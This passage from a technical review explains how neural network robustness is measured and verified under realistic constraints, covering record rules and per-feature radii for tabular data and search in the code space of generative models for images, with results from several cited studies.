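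Rules that multiply two unknowns are harder to include, because linear solvers do not allow them. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from network traffic, where the number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. If the ball contains only a few possible numbers of connections, such as 3, 4 and 5, the solver can try each one. With 4 connections, the rule becomes bytes = 4 × bytes per connection, which is linear. The search can also leave the rule out, but the result is then only an upper bound on the index.

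Thousands of rules can make a query much slower, since each "or" is another choice for the solver. The chain of search sets suggests a way to avoid most of this work:

1. Run the ordinary query without the record rules. If it is unsatisfiable, no realistic counterexample exists either, and the point passes.
2. If the solver returns a counterexample, check it against the rules. If it obeys them all, the point counts.
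3. Otherwise, add only the rules that it breaks and run the query again. For a household with 2.5 bedrooms, the new condition is "at most 2 bedrooms or at least 3".

Bastani and colleagues saved time on images similarly, by adding inequalities only when a solution violated them. If very few recordable inputs lie in the ball, running the model on all of them may be faster. At δ = 0.1, the ball around A contains 25 recordable inputs. With 13 features and five values each, it would contain about 1.2 billion.

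Obtaining the rules also takes time. Sheatsley and colleagues needed about three days for the network connections and one day for the web pages, mostly to group the continuous values. Writing the rules by hand requires someone who understands every column of the data.

### A separate radius for each feature

A milder limit gives each feature its own radius. Income could then vary by 10%, age by one year and the number of bedrooms by one, which avoids the scaling problem in the household survey.

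The new box lies inside the old one only if no feature's radius is larger than the old δ. Otherwise neither box contains the other, and the index may rise or fall. For example, allowing one extra bedroom requires a radius of 0.11 on the survey's scale, slightly more than the 0.1 that Goyal and colleagues used.

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, tested several ways to choose the radii automatically. One sets the radius to zero for features that an attacker cannot change. Another gives a larger radius to features that have more influence on the prediction. A third uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features vary together:

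distance = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z),

where z is the change in the features and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of about 1.03, but raising one and lowering the other gives 4.47. A change that goes against the usual pattern therefore uses up the radius much faster. The limit is softer than a record rule, since it makes an unusual combination more distant without forbidding it.

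Erdemir and colleagues tried to prove that a network would still recognise 1,000 spam accounts on Twitter after small changes to their features. With the same radius for every feature, the proof succeeded for 34.7% of the accounts. It succeeded for 72.6% or 76.8% with radii based on influence, depending on how they measured influence, and for 80.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. The upper bound on the network's index therefore falls from 65% to 20%.

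It is hard to tell how much of this comes from more realistic changes. The paper's formula gives every feature in the influence-based versions a radius at least as large as the uniform one, so the resulting region would contain the entire uniform ball and could not be easier to prove safe. The tests must have used some other scaling, and the regions may have been smaller in the directions that most affect the network's output. Influence on the prediction is also a strange basis for a realistic radius, because it measures how strongly a feature affects the output, not how much the feature varies from one customer to another.

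Another approach is to find how far each feature can vary before a counterexample appears. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, use a verifier to enlarge a box around a record, with separate limits for each feature, as long as the network's label stays the same throughout the box. If all features shared one radius, a single sensitive feature would limit how far the others could vary.

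For a small network that detects harmful PDF files from 135 features, the largest box found had an average width of 0.91, compared with 0.35 for a uniform ball. For a network twice as large, the widths were 0.40 and 0.26. Each box took an average of 42 minutes for the smaller network and 28 for the larger one, so the method is too slow for a large dataset. But for a few important records, it could show which features need close attention and which can vary widely without harm.

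### When an impossible record is worth counting

The case for limiting the search with record rules depends on which records reach the model in practice. A clerk may type an extra zero into an income or enter a child's age for a pensioner. If the lender's software passes that record on, the model will make a decision about it, even if no such applicant could exist. Sheatsley and colleagues assume that a careful system would discard such inputs. If the deployed system does so, the solver should use exactly the same checks. Otherwise, counterexamples among impossible records count as real violations, because the model could receive those records.

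Populations change as well. A lender that opens a branch in a university town will get applicants with combinations of age, income and education that are missing from its old data, and rules learned from those data may exclude them. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest watching for a rising share of new records that break the rules, as a sign that the rules are out of date. This is sensible, but the model will already have made decisions about those records by then.

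The data may also be too limited or one-sided from the start. One rule that Sheatsley and colleagues learned for network connections described a pattern found almost only in "probe" attacks, in which an attacker looks for available services. The rule reflected how the recorded attackers behaved, and future attackers may behave differently.

According to *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), when people change their records deliberately, the search should depend mainly on what a change costs them, not on how similar the two records look. One of its examples is the customer's device. There is no sensible distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, but switching from one to the other costs money. The ball can exclude cheap changes and include expensive ones, and rules about which records are realistic would not correct its shape.

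False alarms can also do harm. A developer who retrains a model to remove them may make it less accurate on real customers while correcting its behavior on customers who cannot exist. False alarms can also make the wrong model look better. On the adult data, the search that ignored the rules found counterexamples for 87.5% of the records with the standard network and 82.0% with TabNet, so TabNet seems slightly more robust. Among records that obey the rules, the figures are 32.4% and 43.7%, so the standard network seems more robust. The reversal is not certain, because all four figures are lower bounds from an attack that Ben-Tov and colleagues had to adapt for TabNet, but it shows that the choice of search set can affect which model a developer picks.

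*TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for the robustness of neural networks on tabular data, found that ignoring record rules overstates robustness and leads people to choose inferior network designs and defences. The likely explanation for the overstatement is that attacks which ignore the rules mostly produce impossible records, which the evaluation then discards. In the bank data, the same filtering problem put the share of clients with a realistic counterexample at 16.0% instead of 27.3%. If the impossible records are counted instead, ignoring the rules understates robustness, as in the chain of search sets, where dropping the rules can only raise the index.

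Unless the deployed system enforces the record rules, it seems best to report two values of the index, one for the full ball and one for the records that obey the rules. If an exact solver finds a low full-ball index, the rules hardly matter. If only the full-ball index is high, someone who knows the data should look at a sample of the excluded counterexamples and judge whether they could occur.

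### Training against impossible records

False alarms might still be useful in training if a model that learns to resist impossible records also resists realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on three tasks. They trained models on altered inputs from a fast but unrealistic search, then measured accuracy against a slower search that produced realistic inputs:

| Task | No special training | Trained on unrealistic inputs | Trained on realistic inputs |
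|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (one of three datasets) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Harmful Windows programs | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The benefit of training on unrealistic inputs ranged from complete protection to almost none. Protection was complete for botnet traffic, which comes from networks of hijacked computers, even though every unrealistic input broke the record rules. The realistic and unrealistic searches had changed the same feature most and moved the records in nearly the same direction. For film reviews, the unrealistic search misspelled words while the realistic one replaced them with synonyms, and training on misspellings gave about half the benefit. In the two tasks other than botnet traffic, using more unrealistic inputs did not help, even with four times as many.

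Allowing unrealistic inputs is appealing because it makes the search faster. Across the three tasks, the realistic searches took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per input. The gap was largest for Windows programs, where the realistic search modified actual files and ran them in isolation to check that they still worked.

That task is also the most informative for the adversity index. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried another search there whose results obeyed all of their record rules, but training on those inputs left accuracy at 75.8%. Distance may explain this more than realism does. The realistic search moved a program's features an average of 42 times the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless program, while the other searches moved them only about 0.02 times that distance. The detector was a tree ensemble, so the gradient-based inputs came from a substitute neural network,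 which may also have made them less useful. A ball that contains no counterexamples contains no realistic ones either, but working programs with very different features can lie far outside it. Adding record rules to the search of such a small ball could only have lowered the index further, and the search would still have missed the changes that deceived the detector.

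## Limiting the search to images a generative model can produce

Record rules work for tables because each column means something by itself, which a single pixel does not. Almost any brightness can occur at any position in some photograph, so limits on individual pixels exclude very little. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, faced this problem with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state, its distance from the centreline and its heading. But a rule about the camera's images would have to specify which combinations of 128 pixels look like a runway, and nobody knows how to write such a rule.

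A generative model learns such a set from examples. Its generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Training adjusts the generator until random codes give images that resemble the training data. A small change in the code tends to alter the whole image in a coordinated way, such as tilting a digit or softening the light on a face. The search can therefore change the code and use the generator to produce each image, instead of changing pixels directly.

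Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and autoencoders are two common kinds of generative model. In a GAN, a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to make it misclassify generated images as real. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns an image into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. Searching around a real image requires its code. An encoder computes this directly, while with a GAN, one can search for a code that reproduces the image.

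### Distance, frequency and severity for codes

*Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) already called a classifier robust if, for a large enough share of random codes, all codes within a fixed distance give correctly classified images. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, turned this idea into a set of measures and computed them for 15 classifiers. They started from Bastani and colleagues' three pixel-space measures:

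- Pointwise robustness becomes the distance in code space to the nearest code whose image the classifier mislabels.
- Frequency becomes the share of anchor points with such a code inside the ball. Buzhinsky and colleagues report the opposite share, so the frequency is one minus their figure.
- Severity becomes the average distance over all anchor points, not just those inside the radius, so a larger value is always better.

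The anchor can be a random code or a real image, which the model first converts to a code. Each class has its own generator, so an image from the "church" generator counts as a church without further checking, however far the code has moved. This works only if the generator keeps producing churches.

The distance is the ℓ2 norm, or straight-line distance, because of how the codes are distributed. Each number in a code follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise that Buzhinsky and colleagues add to codes is also bell-shaped. The log-probability density of a change Δ is then

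constant − ‖Δ‖² / (2s²),

where ‖Δ‖ is the straight-line length of the change and s is the size of the noise. An ℓ2 ball therefore contains exactly those changes that are at least as likely as some threshold. A box would treat moving all the numbers by 0.1 as no larger than moving one of them by 0.1, although it is far less likely. Buzhinsky and colleagues also divide each length by the square root of the number of code entries, which gives a typical code a length of about 1. A radius of 0.1 is then a tenth of a typical code's length.

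Buzhinsky and colleagues centre the ball on a shortened version of the anchor's code, because adding noise makes codes longer than those the generator was trained on. Depending on the assumed noise level, they shrink each code to 89% or 71% of its length. For two of their three tasks, every code has a length of 1, so the centre is 0.106 or 0.293 away from the anchor's code. The radius for those tasks is 0.1, so the ball doesn't contain the anchor's code. The search instead measures robustness around the image generated from the shortened code, which is a somewhat more average-looking image of the class.

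### Following the gradient back to the code

The search is an ordinary gradient attack, except that each step changes the generator's input code instead of the pixels. The program generates an image from the code and computes the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong class's score. It then computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels and, through the generator, the code. A code that makes the margin negative is a counterexample.

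The program can restart from different codes, and Buzhinsky and colleagues generally used 12 restarts. To estimate the distance to the nearest counterexample, the program starts with a very large radius and shrinks the radius to the length of each change it finds. For faces and scenes, they estimated this distance with a single run after checking that restarts made little difference. As with any attack, any error makes the measured frequencies too low and the distances too large.

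### More robust in pixels, no more robust in codes

The three tasks were to read MNIST digits, to predict gender from photographs of faces, and to tell bedrooms from churches. The codes have 64 numbers for digits and 511 for the other two. Of the five classifiers for each task, the most useful comparison is between one with ordinary training and one trained further on images with strong visible noise:

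| Task | Training | Accuracy | Average distance, pixels | Average distance, codes | Frequency, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.089 | 0.330 | 58.3% |
| Digits | With noise | 99.1% | 0.170 | 0.332 | 59.2% |
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 | 67.2% |
| Faces | With noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 | 68.5% |
| Scenes | Ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.106 | 52.7% |
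| Scenes | With noise | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.098 | 63.3% |

The code-space columns use the lower noise level, with real images as anchors. The radius is 0.3 for digits and 0.1 for the rest. Pixel and code distances are both scaled ℓ2 distances, but they are not comparable with each other.

In pixel space, training with noise moves the nearest counterexample 1.9 times as far away for digits, 3.5 times for faces and 5.4 times for scenes. In code space, it has almost no benefit, and for scenes it seems to reduce robustness. Each frequency comes from 600 images, so its standard error is about 2 percentage points. The difference for scenes is too large to be sampling error, but each row describes only one trained network.

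The noise-trained classifiers were consistently more robust in pixel space, but across the ten classifiers for faces and scenes, robustness in code space went along with accuracy on unaltered images instead. Buzhinsky and colleagues offer two explanations and call both speculative. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) similarly reports that classifiers hardened against pixel attacks tended to lose more accuracy under code-space attacks than ordinary ones. Pixel robustness still had an effect in Buzhinsky and colleagues' code-space tests on faces and scenes, where the counterexamples that fooled the noise-trained classifiers altered the picture more, even though the codes had moved no further.

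### Generator and classifier as one network

A solver can replace the attack because the generator's output is the classifier's input. The two networks therefore form a single network that maps a code to a label, with the image as an intermediate layer.

The four-point example can show the steps if x₁ and x₂ stand for two pixels. Suppose a generator has a single code number t and reproduces point A at t = 0:

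x₁ = 0.45 + t

x₂ = 0.60 + 0.5 × ReLU(t)

The query for A with a code radius of 0.1 consists of these parts:

1. The code lies in the ball, so −0.1 ≤ t ≤ 0.1.
2. The generator's two equations give x₁ and x₂.
3. The network's equations give h₁, h₂ and f, as before.
4. The input breaks the rule, so x₁ ≤ 0.5 and f > 0.

The only free variable is t. If all three ReLUs are on, f is −0.05 + 2.5t, so every t above 0.02 and up to 0.05 gives a counterexample. For instance, t = 0.03 gives the input (0.48, 0.615), where f is 0.025. The nearest counterexample in the original search was just over 0.0125 away, but this generator cannot produce it.

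Adding the generator makes the formula larger. Within the ball, the generator's ReLU and h₁ can each be on or off, so the solver has to check up to four cases instead of two.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, solved such queries with Marabou. Their generators, trained on pairs of original and altered images, take an image and a code of 8 numbers and return an altered image, for instance one with fog. Their largest digit classifier has 192 ReLUs. Its generator adds 400 more, plus a sigmoid for each of the 784 pixels. The joined network therefore has 1,376 non-linear units, but the search varies only 8 numbers instead of 784.

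A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. No finite set of straight pieces matches it exactly, so Wu and colleagues first enclose each curve between two straight lines. If Marabou proves the rule for everything between the lines, the rule also holds for the curve. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the program checks whether its pixel values lie on the real curves. If they don't, the program adds bent lines that exclude this false counterexample and runs the query again.

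Their method accepts only linear limits on the code, so it can't search a round ℓ2 ball exactly. A solver can instead search a box that contains the ball, and a proof for the box covers the ball. But the box also includes codes outside the ball. With 8 numbers, its corners are 2.8 times as far from the centre as its sides, and with the 511 numbers of the face codes, they are 22.6 times as far. An exact version of Buzhinsky and colleagues' measure would be much harder to compute than these 8-number queries.

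For each kind of change, Wu and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test images and allowed 20 minutes per query. Some of their results:

| Change | Proved, δ = 0.1 | Proved, δ = 0.2 | Proved, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

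Undecided images count as unproved here, so the frequency for slanted digits is at most 24% at δ = 0.1 and at most 96% at δ = 0.2. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers use such figures to find the changes to which a network is especially vulnerable. That seems risky here, because the share of images proved robust may have fallen from 76% to 4% partly because the queries got harder to decide.

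There is also little reason to use a generator to slant or rotate a digit, since a short formula can do it without error. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) puts hand-coded layers for such changes in front of the classifier. The case for a learned generator is stronger for real fog or lighting, for which nobody has a formula.

### Smaller codes, larger networks

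More recent studies reduce the computation required. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains a full GAN and then a smaller network that copies its images, so the solver has less to analyse. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins a decoder to a driving controller and checks flat-sided regions of code space, each linked to a range of steering actions.

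*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies radio systems that transmit a code instead of an image. Interference really does change the code in these systems, so the ball doesn't have to be justified as a stand-in for similarity. With the encoder, decoder and classifier joined into one network, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN proved 263 of 600 properties. The length of the code made a large difference, as they proved about half the properties with codes of 16 numbers and almost none with codes of 64. Le and colleagues conclude that short codes are more secure, although the unproved properties again include undecided ones.

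For really large classifiers, the only option so far is a weaker kind of guarantee. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, test ResNet-50, a standard image network far larger than those of Wu and colleagues, on generated birds and everyday objects. They add random noise of size σ to the code many times and let the classifier vote. If the leading class gets a share p of the votes and the runner-up a share q, no change to the code shorter than

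σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1, p = 99% and q = 1%, the radius is 0.23. The guarantee is for the vote, not for the network's own answer, and it holds only with high probability because the shares come from sampling. It therefore can't supply an adversity index for the network itself.

The search can also work without anchor points. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a generator that runs in both directions and gives every image a probability density, so the solver can search only the most typical images. In the paper's test, the rule required a digit classifier to be confident. An ordinary query returned meaningless noise as a counterexample, while a search limited to typical images returned a recognisable 7 and 8. The generator's codes can follow a distribution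 whose typical region is an ℓ1 ball, which needs only linear conditions because it limits the sum of the absolute values of a code's entries. But the region searched holds just 1% of what the generator produces, and Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region that an approximate tool proved safe in 20 milliseconds.

### When the generator is at fault

A code-space score depends on both the classifier and the generator. In the two-pixel example, replacing t with 10t in both of the generator's equations would change neither the classifier nor the set of inputs the generator can produce, but it would reduce the distance to the nearest counterexample from 0.02 to 0.002. At a radius of 0.01, A would go from safe to vulnerable.

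Something similar may have happened in Wu and colleagues' tests. For slanted digits, they measured the largest radius within which they could prove their smallest classifier robust. It averaged 0.157 with a generator of 200 hidden units and 0.118 with one of 400. Keeping the smaller generator but switching to their largest classifier lowered the average only to 0.146, so the generator mattered more than the classifier. The larger generator may allow more change within the same radius, or it may just make the proofs harder. Either way, scores from different generators are not comparable.

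*Verification of Neural Networks* assumes that nearby codes give similar images and supports this with a random walk through code space, in which the image mostly changes gradually. A random walk can easily miss the few places where the image changes abruptly. A better test would be to measure how much the image changes within the ball around each anchor and look at the largest changes.

Unrealistic images can also cause false alarms. At the lower noise level, about half of the face counterexamples that Buzhinsky and colleagues found while measuring distances contained visible artifacts. If the same were true of the counterexamples behind the 67.2% in the table, the search would have found a realistic counterexample for only about a third of the faces, though others might exist in the same balls. For digits, the search had to move the codes so far that they left the region where the generator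 had been trained.

When Buzhinsky and colleagues anchored the search at random codes instead of real faces, the frequency for the ordinary classifier rose from 67.2% to 85.3%. They attributed the rise to the poorer quality of the generated images. High accuracy on generated images does not rule out poor image quality. The ordinary scene classifier correctly classified 98.9% of the generated scenes, slightly more than of the real ones, even though the generated scenes had visible flaws.

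Katz and colleagues found that artifacts clustered at the edge of code space. They cut the range of each of their two code numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the codes. They report that this hardly affected how well the generator covered the real images.

Missing images have the opposite effect, because the search cannot find a violation on an image that the generator never produces. One of Katz and colleagues' generators produced only images of the runway between its painted dashes. Even a perfect proof with that generator would not cover what the aircraft does when a dash is in view.

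Testing how well the generator reproduces real images can reveal such gaps. Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image nearest to each of their 10,000 training images, then reported the share of training images within a given distance. This test identified the generator that left out the dashes. Held-out images would be a fairer test, since a generator may have memorised part of its training data, but they would still come from the same 200 metres of runway as the training images.

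Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, whose method Wu and colleagues used to train their generators, add an important condition. The code that reproduces a real altered image must lie inside the ball that the robustness search will use. Otherwise the generator might be able to produce foggy streets, but only from codes that the search never reaches. For each pair of an original x and a real altered version x̃, they compute

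the smallest error between G(x, z) and x̃, over all codes z in the ball,

where G is the generator. This works on held-out pairs as well as on training pairs.

For CIFAR-10 photographs with common kinds of damage, such as blur, the error was 0.005, compared with 0.029 for a random code in the ball. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical pixel is off by about 0.07, or 18 steps on the scale of 255. Attacks on standard CIFAR-10 networks need to change each pixel by at most 8 steps. A real photograph can therefore be misclassified even if it lies close to a generated one that the solver has proved safe.

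A combined search could close part of this gap by allowing a small pixel change on top of each generated image, but it would make the queries harder again because every pixel becomes a free variable. Katz and colleagues leave that search for future work.

The best way to check for false alarms is to look at the counterexamples. Wu and colleagues point out that a person can usually tell whether the classifier or the generator has failed, and that the generator's failures show where it needs more training data. A study could ask people who don't know the intended class to label a random sample of counterexamples, and report how many they label correctly. The frequency of counterexamples mainly measures the generator's failures if people get most of the labels wrong. If they get most of them right, the classifier has a real weakness, even if the generator is poor elsewhere.
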